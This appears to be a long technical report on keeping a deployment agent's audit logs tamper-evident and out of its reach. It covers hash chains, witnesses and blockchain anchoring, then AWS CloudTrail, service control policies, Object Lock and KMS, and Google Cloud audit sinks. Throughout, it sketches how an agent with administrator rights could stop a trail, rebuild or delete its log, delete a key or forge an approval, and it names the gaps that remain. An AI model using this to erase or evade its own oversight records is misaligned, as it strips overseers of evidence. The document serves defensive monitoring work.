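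Crosby and Wallach's design also lets the writer of an event attach labels to it, which the logging program carries up into the tree. If the deployment agent's gateway labelled every deletion, a reviewer could ask for all deletions and receive a list with a proof that it omits no event with that label. The design relies on whoever submits an event to label it correctly, so a deletion without the right label would be missing from the list. A company can use the same mechanism to purge old entries on an agreed schedule and prove that it purged nothing else.

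These proofs work only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a log's keeper knows nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries under that root without risk. Their design therefore requires whoever submits an event to pass the signed root to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be honest. Over time, auditors who check only a random selection of roots will almost certainly catch a keeper who tampers regularly.

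The web already works this way on a large scale. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and Certificate Transparency lists these certificates in public logs. According to the Internet Engineering Task Force draft *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone can monitor the logs and act on a certificate that looks wrong. Someone who has seen a log's signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to provide one is evidence that the log is at fault. The comparison with agents is limited because certificates are public, and many browsers and website owners have a reason to watch them. The log of a company's deployment agent is confidential, and perhaps nobody outside the company wants to see it until something goes wrong.

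### What a witness stores

The company can periodically send an outside witness the number of log entries and the latest hash, and the witness stores both with the date. The witness doesn't need to see the entries themselves.

In the three-entry example, the witness would hold "3 entries, hash 141". If the company later presents a file with two entries, the reviewer sees that at least one is missing, even though the chain of two is valid. If the company presents the rebuilt log, the count matches but the final hash is 733. If the log has since grown to ten entries, the reviewer recalculates the chain up to entry 3 and expects to find 141 there. The hash alone is enough to detect a shortened log, but with the count the reviewer can also see how many entries are missing.

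Anyone who controls the log can still rewrite entries added since the last deposit, so longer intervals between deposits leave more of the log exposed. A company could also stop making deposits. If it has promised one every hour, a customer who checks will notice a missing deposit, but can't tell from that alone whether the cause was a cover-up or a network fault.

Schneier and Kelsey describe a version without a dedicated witness, in which several logging machines regularly record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. An intruder who rewrites one machine's log then has to rewrite the logs on the others too. A company with many agents could do this cheaply, provided the agents don't share a role with access to all the logs. The arrangement doesn't protect customers from the company, which runs every machine.

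### A recorder in the agent's program and an anchor on a public ledger

Two recent tools for agents combine these parts in different ways. halo-record is an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that runs inside the agent's program. After a developer adds one line of code, the package writes a record for each tool call, model call, data access and approval. It replaces the raw inputs with hashes and redacted summaries, and it links the records in a SHA-256 chain that anyone can check without a key. An optional function sends the record count and latest hash to a witness.

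In *Show HN*, his launch thread on the forum Hacker News, brian_kuan said that a proxy between the agent and the model misses what happens in the agent's own code, such as a database query or an email. A recorder inside the agent's program can capture these actions, but it has the same permissions as the program. If the agent can run commands as the program's user, it can edit the record file and rebuild the chain, which requires no secret.

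The package's documentation nevertheless states that a chain held by the operator proves integrity. Readers in the thread correctly objected that someone who holds the whole chain can edit an entry and recompute the rest. Kuan agreed with one of them that the protection comes from publishing checkpoints. The documentation also says that completeness requires a witness, but even a witness can't reveal events that the recorder never wrote down.

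A witness run by the vendor gives the customer no assurance, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. One reader of the launch thread thought the main difficulty was the lack of a well-known organisation to host a witness, and Kuan agreed that the witness had to be outside the vendor. He hopes to fund the project with a hosted witness service. In August 2026 he described most adopters as engineers and security researchers trying it out.

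*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) replaces the witness with a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together and whose past entries are very hard for any one party to change. The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores the proposed action, any approval, what ran and what changed. It chains the events, groups every 100 of them into a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root with the previous group's result. It then writes the combined 32-byte value to the ledger, a step called anchoring. Two companies in a dispute don't need to have chosen a witness beforehand, because either of them, or a court, can read the ledger.

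Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead on artificial workloads. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds with all protections and 20.3 with plain logging, a difference that is negligible beside almost any tool call. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the program had to prepare and sign an entry for the ledger. They estimated the fee for anchoring 100,000 events at $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and at $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine measurements on a test network with assumed prices, and actual prices fluctuate.

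Smaller groups cost more but leave fewer events exposed. If an agent produces one event per second, groups of 10 cost $22.95 per 100,000 events on the cheaper network and leave at most about ten seconds of activity unanchored. Groups of 1,000 cost 23 cents and leave at most about 17 minutes unanchored.

The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often their verification program noticed:

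| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain failed to detect edits and deletions only at the last event, which has no successor to expose the change. But an editor who rebuilt the chain would have gone undetected at all ten positions, so the 90% applies only to tampering by someone who left the rest of the file alone. The Merkle tree's 100% also holds only if nobody has changed the hashes that the recorder stored when it closed each group, and someone in full control of the machine could replace those too. The bottom row is the most informative because a second history is internally valid, so only the copy on the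 ledger reveals it.

That result supports keeping an outside copy, but it does not show that the copy has to be on a blockchain, because Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare a blockchain with signed digests or a timestamping service. They write that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is sufficient for internal audits, and that parties who already share an auditor may do better with a transparency log. A blockchain is worth the added complexity when organisations that never agreed on a neutral party end up in a dispute. The company with the deployment agent mainly wants to know what its own software did, so a blockchain would be an odd place to start.

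Buyers can't yet rely on a common format for such records. *Agent Action Receipts*, an August 2026 proposal submitted through the IETF, lists seven other drafts for signed or linked records of agent activity. One of them provides for an independent custodian of the log.

### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

Some engineers conclude that the log's location hardly matters because, if every change is detectable, the agent's owner can leave the file on the agent's machine and avoid setting up a second account with separate administrators. Kuan writes that chaining the log's entries doesn't prevent writes to the log but makes any edit detectable. Crosby and Wallach give a more careful version of this view. They consider it impractical to stop an untrusted keeper from destroying records it holds, so they aim to guarantee detection and rely on separate copies to preserve the data.

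Detection can strongly deter tampering with a log. A software vendor whose log has a gap may lose the customer, whatever the missing entries recorded. Detection could also deter an agent in Gans and Holden's model, where sanctions fail if the agent can erase the evidence of a violation. If the provider penalised a gap in the log as heavily as the violation, the agent would gain nothing by erasing the entries. But the provider would then also penalise agents whose logs were lost in a disk failure.

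Cryptography can show that log entries are missing, but it can't recover their contents. Suppose a witness recorded a count of 9,000 entries at noon, and the deployment agent's log now has 8,600. A reviewer knows that 400 entries are gone, but not which databases the agent opened or which files it deleted. If a customer asks whether the agent touched its data, the company can't answer, and it may have to treat every customer as affected.

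Schneier and Kelsey wrote in 1998 that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion of log entries, and that preventing it takes a medium nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. An anchor on a ledger doesn't prevent deletion either. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that if the company loses the events and has no other copy, the ledger proves that a log existed, but nobody can recover its contents.

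The objection is therefore decisive for a company that needs to reconstruct events, and the remedy is to send a second copy of the log promptly to a place outside the agent's permissions. At 512 bytes per event, a million events take up about half a gigabyte, though storing the full contents of tool calls can take much more. The copy also makes the hashes more useful, because if the file on the agent's machine differs from the one in the archive, the reviewer can calculate the latest hash of each and see which one matches the witness's record.

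## How Amazon Web Services keeps logs out of an agent's reach

The deployment agent has administrator rights in the account that holds its own log files. The company can fix this without removing the rights the agent needs for releases, by moving the log files and the authority over them to accounts where the agent has no rights. The approvals table needs a different fix and stays where it is for now.

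The company first joins its accounts with AWS Organizations, a service for managing many accounts together. The account that creates the organisation is its management account, and AWS calls the others member accounts. The example needs three accounts:

```
management account         owns the trail and sets rules for the other accounts
  |-- deployment account   runs the agent, which keeps its administrator rights
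  |-- log archive account  holds the log files and the key that encrypts them
```

### Delivering the log to another account

CloudTrail records requests to the control plane, the part of the cloud platform that receives and authorises requests to create, change or delete resources. The trail that collected these entries originally belonged to the deployment account, so the agent's administrator rights covered it too.

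An organisation trail belongs to the management account and logs events in every account in the organisation. According to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*, CloudTrail puts a copy of the trail in each member account. Users there with CloudTrail permissions can see the copy, but they can't delete it, turn logging on or off, or change which events it logs. If the company later opens an account for a second agent, CloudTrail starts logging there automatically.

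CloudTrail works in the member accounts through a service-linked role, which AWS defines for one of its own services. AWS says an administrator can delete such a role only after deleting the resources that depend on it. The agent can't delete the organisation trail, so it can't remove CloudTrail's role either, even by mistake while cleaning up unused roles.

The trail can still miss events because of its geographical settings. AWS divides its platform into Regions, groups of data centres in different parts of the world, and customers have to switch on some of them before use. If the company creates the trail in one of these opt-in Regions, a member account that hasn't switched on the same Region sends no events to the trail. According to AWS, trails created in its web console cover all enabled Regions, but trails created with the command-line tool cover only one unless the engineer adds an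 option. An agent that seems to have been idle may have been working in a Region that the trail didn't cover.

The trail delivers its files to a bucket in the log archive account. By default, only the account that owns a bucket can use it, as AWS's *Amazon S3 bucket policy for CloudTrail* explains, so the archive's administrators have to write a bucket policy that lets CloudTrail in. Set out in words, its main rule is:

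```
who:      the CloudTrail service
may:      write files
where:    in the organisation's folder of the archive bucket
only if:  the files come from the trail "company-trail" in the management account
```

The agent's role does not appear in this policy, and its administrator rights apply only within the deployment account, so the agent can't read, replace or delete files in the archive. The condition in the last line also stops any other trail from writing to the bucket. AWS Control Tower, which sets up organisations with ready-made rules, uses a looser condition. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 bucket policy in the audit account*, it lets CloudTrail write on behalf of any account in the organisation.

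In AWS's example, the management account owns the bucket, but the dedicated archive account that AWS recommends elsewhere is the better choice here. It lets reviewers read the logs without entering the management account, where a careless or dishonest person could do far more damage.

A mistake in the bucket policy can stop delivery. CloudTrail creates an organisation trail even if the policy is wrong, so the trail's existence does not show that files are arriving. When the bucket is unreachable, CloudTrail tries to redeliver the files for 30 days, and AWS charges for the events in the meantime. An administrator who checks the trail's delivery status every week would find the fault in time to recover the files, but checking only every quarter might be too late.

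### Who may stop the trail

Only the management account and delegated administrators can change or delete the organisation trail. A delegated administrator is a member account that the management account chooses to run CloudTrail for the whole organisation. An organisation can have up to three, according to AWS's *Organization delegated administrator*. If the management account or a delegated administrator deletes the trail, it disappears from every member account, according to AWS's *Deleting a trail with the CloudTrail console*. The company should therefore never choose the deployment account as a delegated administrator.

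For the other member accounts, the company can set limits with a service control policy (SCP). AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes this as a policy that sets the maximum permissions available to users and roles in member accounts. It never grants a permission. A role can perform an action only if the role's own policies and every SCP above its account allow it. AWS publishes a sample SCP for protecting a trail, which comes to this in shortened form:

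```
"Effect":    "Deny"
"Action":    "cloudtrail:StopLogging", "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail",
             "cloudtrail:UpdateTrail", "cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors"
"Resource":  the protected trail
"Condition": unless the request comes from the named automation role
```

StopLogging suspends the trail and DeleteTrail removes it. The other two actions are easier to overlook. UpdateTrail can send the log files to a different bucket, and PutEventSelectors can change which events the trail records. A trail that still runs but records almost nothing could pass a quick inspection.

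AWS intends the exception in the last line for the software that sets up a company's infrastructure, and a deployment agent may well be that software. If the agent runs under the exempt role, the SCP doesn't restrict it. The company should keep a separate role for changes to logging and make sure the agent can't switch to it.

#### What happens when an administrator asks to stop logging

Suppose the old trail still exists in the deployment account, and an engineer asks the agent to cut the company's cloud bill. The agent notices two trails that record much the same events and requests StopLogging for the old one. Its role has AdministratorAccess, an AWS policy that allows every action on every resource. AWS (2025) describes the order in which the platform evaluates such a request:

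1. AWS gathers all the policies that apply and looks for an explicit denial. It finds one in the SCP, refuses the request and stops the evaluation. AdministratorAccess makes no difference.
2. If the company had not written that SCP, AWS would next check that the organisation's policies allow the action. By default they allow everything.
3. AWS would then look for a policy on the resource itself, and for a policy on the agent's role that allows the action. AdministratorAccess does.
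4. A permissions boundary, which caps what a single role can do, or a session policy could still block the request. The agent's role has neither, so AWS would stop the trail.

The agent can't get around the refusal by changing its own permissions. It can create a second role with AdministratorAccess, but the SCP applies to that role too, and to the deployment account's root user. Removing the SCP requires permissions in the management account.

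A request to delete a file in the archive fails even without an explicit denial, because the archive's bucket policy doesn't allow it.

AWS's sample includes a test in which someone signs in with a role that has CloudTrail access and no exemption, then tries to stop logging. The tester should see "Access Denied". The company should run this test with the agent's own role, on a trail it can safely interrupt. AWS's documentation explains how the platform evaluates policies, but it can't show that a particular company attached the right policy to the right account.

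#### Whether the policy is still needed

An SCP against stopping an organisation trail may seem redundant, because member accounts can't stop the trail anyway. According to AWS's *Mandatory controls*, Control Tower has dropped a similar rule, which forbade changes to CloudTrail's configuration in all its customers' organisations. Versions 4.0 and later of its standard set-up don't deploy the rule, because it protected the trails that older versions created in each account. Control Tower deletes the rule when a customer upgrades.

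The SCP still helps in two situations. First, some companies keep trails in individual accounts, for instance because a team wants its own copy, and after the upgrade nothing protects these trails unless the company writes its own SCP. Second, an SCP also applies to delegated administrators, so the company can let a security team's account manage CloudTrail day to day without letting it delete the trail.

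An SCP can also stop the account from leaving the organisation. When an account leaves, CloudTrail removes the organisation trail from it and stops logging there, though the earlier files stay in the archive. AWS's *SCPs and RCPs for projects* includes a ready-made policy, BlockOrgEscape, which denies closing the account, among other actions.

#### What service control policies don't restrict

The most important exception is the management account, where SCPs do not restrict any users or roles. Anyone with administrator rights there can delete the organisation trail, remove the SCPs or take an account out of the organisation. An agent should have no role in that account. The company should also keep other work out of it, because each person or program with access adds credentials that an intruder could steal.

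If someone disables SCPs from the management account, AWS detaches every SCP in the organisation at once. Enabling them again restores only the default policy, which allows everything, and an administrator has to reattach the others by hand. After any such change, the company needs to check that its own SCPs are attached as well as that the feature is on.

SCPs also don't restrict service-linked roles, so a badly written SCP can't stop CloudTrail from logging activity in a member account.

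SCPs also don't restrict people outside the organisation. An SCP on the archive account limits only that account's own users and roles. If the bucket policy gives access to another company's account, such as an outside auditor's, the SCP doesn't apply to the auditor's staff. Resource control policies do cover them, because these policies apply to the resources in an account instead of its users. The company could use one to stop everybody, including outside users, from deleting anything in the archive bucket.

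AWS advises customers to test a service control policy on a few accounts before applying it to the whole organisation, because a mistake can lock people out of services they need. If an administrator removes the default policy without replacing it, every action in the affected member accounts fails, including the agent's releases.

### Storage that refuses to delete

The agent can no longer reach the log files, but the archive's administrators can. One of them might delete the wrong folder, delete logs to hide something, or have their credentials stolen. Immutable storage can protect the files from administrators too.

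On AWS this feature is S3 Object Lock (S3 is the service that provides storage buckets). AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that Object Lock works only in buckets that keep every version of a file. If someone uploads a new file under an old name, S3 stores it as a new version and leaves the locked one unchanged. Each version has its own date until which S3 must keep it. The company can set a default retention period for the bucket, which S3 adds to each new file's creation time to calculate that date.

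The company also has to choose between two modes. In governance mode, a user with the BypassGovernanceRetention permission can delete a locked file or shorten its retention period. The user must include an explicit instruction to bypass the lock in the request, but the S3 console adds it automatically. An administrator with this permission who clicks "delete" in the console therefore deletes the file, perhaps without realising it was locked.

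In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten its retention period, not even the account's root user. According to AWS, the only way to remove the file early is to delete the whole account. This is another reason to deny account closure through an SCP and to give few people access to the management account, which SCPs don't restrict.

#### A 365-day lock on day 200

Suppose the company sets a default period of 365 days, and CloudTrail delivers a log file on 1 January 2026. S3 will keep the file locked until 1 January 2027. On day 200, 20 July 2026, that lock has 165 days left, but a file delivered that day is locked for its own 365 days, until 20 July 2027. Each file's lock therefore expires on a date set by when CloudTrail delivered the file.

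What someone can do to the January file on day 200 depends on the mode:

| Request | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Delete this version permanently | Needs the bypass permission | Nobody can |
| Shorten the retention period | Needs the bypass permission | Nobody can |
| Extend the retention period | Needs permission to set retention | Needs permission to set retention |
| Delete the file without naming a version | S3 hides the file behind a marker and keeps the locked version | S3 hides the file behind a marker and keeps the locked version |

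If someone deletes a locked file without naming a version, S3 reports success and the file disappears from the ordinary listing. This can mislead a reviewer into thinking the file is gone, but the locked version still exists, and listing all versions will show it.

On day 200 an administrator could also reduce the bucket's default retention period from 365 days to 30. The January file keeps its retention date, because S3 fixed it when the file arrived, but later files get only 30 days. The right to change the default is therefore worth watching even in compliance mode, because someone who expects to misbehave in August could shorten the default in July.

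If an investigation begins on day 200 and may last longer than 165 days, the company can extend the retention period or place a legal hold on the file. S3 keeps the file until someone removes the hold, which anyone with permission to place holds can do. An extension in compliance mode protects the file better because nobody can reverse it, but the company must then keep the file for the full period even if the investigation ends early.

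After the 365 days, S3 allows log files to be deleted but keeps them indefinitely by default. A company that wants them deleted automatically has to set up a lifecycle rule, an instruction to S3 to delete files once they reach a certain age. AWS also suggests requiring a second proof of identity for deletions in the log bucket, but S3 doesn't support that setting together with lifecycle rules. A company that has to delete its logs on schedule would do better with Object Lock.

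S3 also offers variable retention for cases where the company doesn't know in advance how long it will need the files. The files stay locked until someone requests their release, and then for a set time afterward. For example, the company could keep an agent's logs for as long as it uses the agent and for one year after retiring it.

#### Locking the wrong data

In compliance mode, a file locked for too long by mistake can't be unlocked early. Suppose an engineer applies the lock to the bucket where the deployment agent stores software builds, and types 3,650 days instead of 365. If the agent stores 50 gigabytes a day and nobody notices for a month, the company must store and pay for 1.5 terabytes of old builds for about ten years. It can shorten the default retention period for new files, but that doesn't change the lock on existing ones. If the bucket is in the log archive account, deleting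 the account to get rid of the builds would also destroy the logs.

A log can also contain data that nobody should keep. CloudTrail entries include request details, so if an agent has put a customer's name in a resource's name, the lock preserves it along with the rest of the file.

AWS recommends testing the settings in governance mode before switching to compliance mode. A company using AWS can also set minimum and maximum retention periods in the bucket policy, and it should use the locked bucket only for CloudTrail's files. For a small company, governance mode may be enough if no person or program has the bypass permission in day-to-day work. It prevents most accidents and still lets the company correct an error. Compliance mode is worth the lost flexibility when the company has to convince outsiders that the files are unchanged, because without it the company's own administrators could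 have changed them.

### Why the archive account should own the encryption key

S3 encrypts the log files, and the company can choose whether Amazon manages the key or the company manages it in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). AWS's documentation is inconsistent about which option CloudTrail uses by default, so the company should specify a key when it creates the trail. According to AWS's *Security OU*, a key that the company manages adds a second level of access control, because a reader then needs permission both to read the file and to decrypt it.

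This benefit depends on who controls the key. Suppose the key stayed in the deployment account, where an engineer created it for the old trail. The agent's administrator rights would then let it disable or delete the key. Object Lock protects the encrypted files but not the key, so if the agent deleted the key during a clean-up, every file would remain in the archive under a valid 365-day lock and be unreadable. New entries could also be lost, because CloudTrail needs permission to use the key when it encrypts and delivers a file.

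If the archive account owns the key, the agent has no such power. Most AWS resources accept permission from either the user's policies or the resource's own policy, but a KMS key's policy must explicitly allow access. The archive's administrators can write a key policy that lets CloudTrail encrypt files and lets named reviewers decrypt them. They can leave themselves off the list of reviewers and run the archive without reading everyone's activity.

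An archive administrator can't delete a log file under a compliance lock, but one who can delete the encryption key can make all the files unreadable. The company should use an SCP on the archive account to block deletion of the key, or give control of the key to someone who doesn't administer the bucket.

Control Tower protects some of these settings automatically. AWS's *Mandatory controls* includes a rule against changing the encryption settings of the log archive buckets that Control Tower created. An optional rule in AWS's *Elective controls with preventive behavior* forbids changes to the archive's bucket policy. Control Tower's rules typically exempt a role named AWSControlTowerExecution, which the service uses to do its own work. An agent that could use this role would be exempt too.

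### Checking the files with signed digests

Locks and policies can fail, so the company also needs a way to find out whether a log file has changed. CloudTrail offers one in its digest files, which combine a hash chain with signatures. Every hour CloudTrail writes a digest that lists the log files it delivered in the past hour, with a SHA-256 hash of each. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* gives an example, of which these are the most important parts:

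```
"digestEndTime":           "2015-08-17T15:01:31Z"
"previousDigestHashValue": "97fb791c..."
"logFiles":                one file, with "hashValue": "9bb6196f..."
```

The second line links the digest to the one before it. Amazon signs each digest with a private key that its customers never hold, and uses a different key for each Region. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, this makes it computationally infeasible to change, delete or forge a log file without detection. The signature is useful even to a reviewer who distrusts the customer, because the customer's administrators can't produce a valid signature for a false file. The reviewer still has to trust Amazon, which writes the entries, stores them and signs the digests.

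CloudTrail delivers a digest even for hours with no activity. An empty digest is evidence that CloudTrail delivered no log files in that hour, so the reviewer can distinguish an hour without activity from one whose log files someone removed.

#### Running the check

Switching the feature on produces the digests, but somebody has to compare them with the log files, for example by running the validate-logs command in AWS's command-line tool. As AWS describes it, the command starts with the most recent digest in the chosen period. It confirms that the digest is in its original location and has a valid signature, compares the hash of each listed log file, then moves to the previous digest. For an organisation trail, the reviewer has to give the number of the account to check. The company could schedule the command to run daily under a role that can only read the archive.

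The command can report every log file as valid even when there is an hour of logs it could not check. In AWS's example, the summary lists 22 of 23 digests and 63 of 63 log files as valid. The remaining digest failed the signature check, and AWS points out that nobody can then draw any conclusion about the log files that digest lists.

The command also checks only the files that a digest lists, so it would not report a false log file that someone had placed in the bucket. A reviewer who doubts a particular file has to request the detailed output and see whether the file appears there.

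The company may want to copy its earlier log files from the old bucket in the deployment account to the archive. AWS's validation command works only on files in their original location, so the company needs its own program to validate the copies. The company should also run AWS's command before copying and keep the result. Even a clean result has limited value for the period when the agent controlled the trail, because the agent could have switched off logging or the digests.

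#### Gaps in the chain

If someone turns off digests for eight days and then turns them on again, CloudTrail never creates digests for the log files it delivered during that time. The first digest after the gap has empty fields where the link to the previous digest should be. This is normal for a trail's first digest, but later in the trail it shows that someone stopped and restarted either the digests or the logging itself. When someone stops logging, CloudTrail delivers a final digest that can cover events up to and including the request to stop, so the last entry before the gap may identify who made the request.

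The digest chain can look broken even when nobody has tampered with the logs. After a fault in the bucket policy or in CloudTrail, digests can arrive late and out of order, which can leave gaps in the chain until the rest arrive. CloudTrail also issues supplementary digests for log files it processed too late to include in the original ones. Before concluding that someone tampered with the logs, the reviewer should look up the trail's delivery errors and repeat the check later.

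Whether digests are on by default again depends on the tool. The console enables them for new trails, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, but the command-line tool leaves them off unless the user asks for them. If an engineer or an agent created the trail from the command line with the default settings, the company has no digests for past months and can't create them now.

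#### The 90-day event history

CloudTrail's 90-day event history is separate from the trail, so it needs no bucket and continues when someone stops the trail. A reviewer can compare the history with the archive. If the history records a deletion that is missing from the archive, the problem is in the trail's settings, the delivery or the storage.

The history shows only the account in which the reviewer has signed in, so a reviewer in the management account doesn't see the deployment account's events. The company should create a read-only role for reviewers in the deployment account and deny the agent the right to alter that role, for example with an SCP. The history also goes back only 90 days, so on day 200 of the 365-day lock, the archive is the only copy of events from the first 110 days.

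### What the repair costs

AWS estimates that management events make up only about 5% of all CloudTrail events. It doesn't charge for the first trail that delivers them, but it does charge for further copies. AWS's *Prepare for creating a trail for your organization* suggests deleting trails in member accounts that the company no longer needs. In the example, this would remove the old trail, which the agent could otherwise still alter if no SCP protected it. The company should first confirm that the new trail is delivering files, so that the change leaves no gap in the log.

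The company also pays to store the files and for any KMS key it manages itself. A compliance lock commits the company to paying for storage for the whole retention period. Staff time is probably the larger expense, because someone has to administer an account that the release engineers can't enter, run the digest checks and respond to alerts. In a company with three engineers, one person may hold the credentials for all three accounts, in which case the arrangement protects the log only from the agent.

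### Permissions before and after the repair

The table is for a setup with an organisation trail, a 365-day compliance lock, service control policies that protect the trail and the key, and no role for the agent outside the deployment account.

| Permission | Holder before | Holder after | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, delete or redirect the trail | The agent's role | The management account, and delegated administrators unless an SCP denies it | An intruder or insider in the management account |
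| Choose which events the trail logs | The agent's role | The management account and delegated administrators | The company leaves out events it later needs |
| Write files to the log bucket | The agent's role and CloudTrail | CloudTrail, for one named trail | An error in the bucket policy stops delivery |
| Delete or replace log files | The agent's role | Nobody for 365 days | Someone deletes the whole archive account |
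| Change the bucket policy or the default retention period | The agent's role | The archive's administrators | New files fail to arrive or get a shorter lock |
| Disable or delete the encryption key | The agent's role | The archive's administrators, as far as the SCP allows | Locked files become unreadable |
| Read the log files | The agent's role | Named reviewers | Nobody reads them |
| Change the SCPs | Nobody, as there were none | The management account | One setting detaches all of them |
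| Sign the digests | Amazon | Amazon | Nobody runs the check |
| Write to the approvals table | The agent's role | The agent's role | The agent can still forge an approval |

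## How Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure separate logs from the systems they record

On Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, as on AWS, the company with the deployment agent would copy the log to a place where the agent has no permissions and lock the copy for a fixed period. The platforms differ in which logs a customer can switch off, who controls the export and what a lock covers.

A Google Cloud project and an Azure subscription each do roughly the job of an AWS account. Larger units contain them:

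```
AWS:           organisation > account
Google Cloud:  organisation > folder > project
Azure:         tenant > management group > subscription
```

Suppose the agent has the Owner role in its own project or subscription and no role anywhere else. This role gives it full control of the resources there, like AdministratorAccess on AWS.

### Google Cloud

#### Logs that a project owner can't switch off

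Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes four types of audit log. Two go to a log bucket named _Required, and the other two go to one named _Default unless the customer sends them elsewhere. Google Cloud keeps entries in _Required for 400 days and those in _Default for 30, though a customer can change the 30-day period.

| Audit log | What it records | Can a customer stop it? | Kept for |
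|---|---|---|---|
| Admin Activity | Changes to a resource's configuration, such as a new server or a changed permission | No | 400 days |
| System Event | Configuration changes by Google's own systems, such as automatic scaling | No | 400 days |
| Data Access | Reads of configuration, and reads and writes of the customer's data | Yes; off by default except for BigQuery, a data warehouse | 30 days |
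| Policy Denied | Requests that a service refused because of a security policy | Only by excluding entries from storage | 30 days |

Google Cloud writes the Admin Activity log even if someone disables the platform's logging API. It keeps the entries for 400 days in a bucket called _Required, and nobody can delete the bucket, shorten the retention period or choose which entries go there. If a customer complains six months after a bad release, a reviewer can still see which servers and permissions the agent changed, even if the company never set up any logging. AWS CloudTrail's event history keeps entries for only 90 days.

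Google Cloud's default logging covers the approvals table no better than AWS's does. Changing a row is an operation on the customer's data, so it belongs in the Data Access log, which is off by default for most databases. Google's MCP servers, which give models access to its services through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, also write Data Access entries only after the customer enables them. The same is true of Google's Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. With the default settings, a reviewer could learn that the agent created a database but not what it wrote there.

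#### Copying entries to an archive project

Google Cloud's _Required bucket can hold only entries from its own project, so a company that wants those entries elsewhere must copy them. A sink does this by sending every entry that matches a filter to a chosen destination. The agent can change or delete the sinks in its own project.

An aggregated sink belongs to the organisation or a folder and covers all the projects below it. According to Google Cloud, creating one requires the Owner, Logging Admin or Logs Configuration Writer role on that organisation or folder, and a role on a single project isn't enough. Google Cloud's *Aggregated sinks overview* explains that each new entry goes to the aggregated sinks first and then to the project's own sinks. The agent therefore can't keep an entry out of the archive by changing the sinks in its project.

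The company can choose between two kinds of aggregated sink. A non-intercepting sink leaves the project's own copies of its logs in place, so engineers can still read them there. An intercepting sink stops matching entries from reaching the project's other sinks, except the one that feeds the _Required bucket. It suits Data Access entries that might contain sensitive details, because the agent's project never stores them. Google advises customers to test the filter with a non-intercepting sink first. A wrong filter on an intercepting sink could keep entries from engineers who need them.

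The archive can also stay empty even when the aggregated sink works. If the destination is a project, that project's built-in sinks ignore Admin Activity entries from other projects. The entries arrive but are not stored until an administrator creates a sink for them or edits the _Default sink. A reviewer should therefore check that the archive contains a recent entry, not only that the aggregated sink exists.

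#### The sink's own identity

An AWS archive accepts logs from the CloudTrail service, whereas Google Cloud gives the sink its own identity, called a writer identity. This is a service account, an account for a program instead of a person. According to Google Cloud, the logging service creates the account, and an owner of the destination project then has to grant it permission to write there. For a storage bucket, the usual role is Storage Object Creator. The person who sets up the sink doesn't need any rights in the archive.

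All the sinks in a project normally share one service account, as do all the sinks at the organisation level. An engineer may have first exported the logs through a sink in the deployment project, and the archive's owner may have given that project's service account write access. The agent could then create another sink in the project, and the archive would accept whatever that sink sent, including output from the agent's own programs. Once the company has an aggregated sink, it should revoke the project account's access to the archive. It should also limit the aggregated sink's filter to audit logs, as Google's tutorial on central log storage does, because a sink without a filter forwards every entry.

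#### Two kinds of lock

The archive can store entries in a log bucket, where reviewers can search them directly, or as files in a Cloud Storage bucket. Google offers a lock for each type of bucket, and the two locks work differently.

Google Cloud lets customers keep entries in a log bucket for between 1 and 3,650 days, according to *Configure log buckets*. An administrator can lock the bucket with a command, but not in the web console. The lock is permanent, and nobody can update or delete the bucket once it is locked. A customer who no longer wants the bucket has to wait until every entry has expired and then contact Google support.

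Without a lock, the company has seven days to reverse a shortened retention period or recover a deleted log bucket. Shortening the period hides the entries that have expired under the new setting, but they reappear if an administrator lengthens it again in time. A daily check of the settings would leave time to act, but a monthly one would usually come too late.

Google Cloud's feature for files is called Bucket Lock. The company sets a retention policy on the whole bucket, and Google Cloud applies it to both existing and new files. Once an administrator locks the policy, nobody can remove it or shorten the retention period, though an administrator can still extend it. Nobody can give new files a shorter period either, whereas an administrator on AWS can still do that in compliance mode.

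Google also will not destroy an encryption key that still protects unexpired files in a locked bucket. On AWS, the company had to guard the key separately.

Storage buckets used as log destinations have no retention policy by default, according to *2.3 Ensure That Retention Policies on Cloud Storage Buckets*, a configuration check from the security company Tenable.

The archive project itself remains a weak point because its owner can remove any lien that blocks its deletion and then shut it down. Google places this lien automatically when an administrator locks a storage bucket's policy, but an administrator has to add it by hand for a locked log bucket. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, the owner has 30 days to reverse a shutdown before Google deletes everything in the project, but Google may delete files in Cloud Storage after seven days. Google emails the person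 who shut the project down and the company's registered technical contacts. At least one of those contacts should be someone who doesn't own the archive.

#### What the agent can do as project owner

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to reduce the project's logging bill, and the agent goes too far by disabling the logging interface. Google still writes Admin Activity entries. If the agent then tries to delete the _Required bucket, Google Cloud blocks the deletion.

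The _Default bucket is easier to empty. The agent can't delete the bucket, but it can shorten the retention period or stop new entries from going there. It can also delete all of a log's entries with one request, which Google Cloud's *Method: projects.logs.delete* limits to the _Default bucket. Deleting the Data Access log this way removes the project's own entries, but the archive still has any that the aggregated sink had already copied. If the agent also switches off Data Access logging, neither the bucket nor the archive receives new entries. Switching it off is a configuration change, so it should leave an entry in the Admin Activity log.

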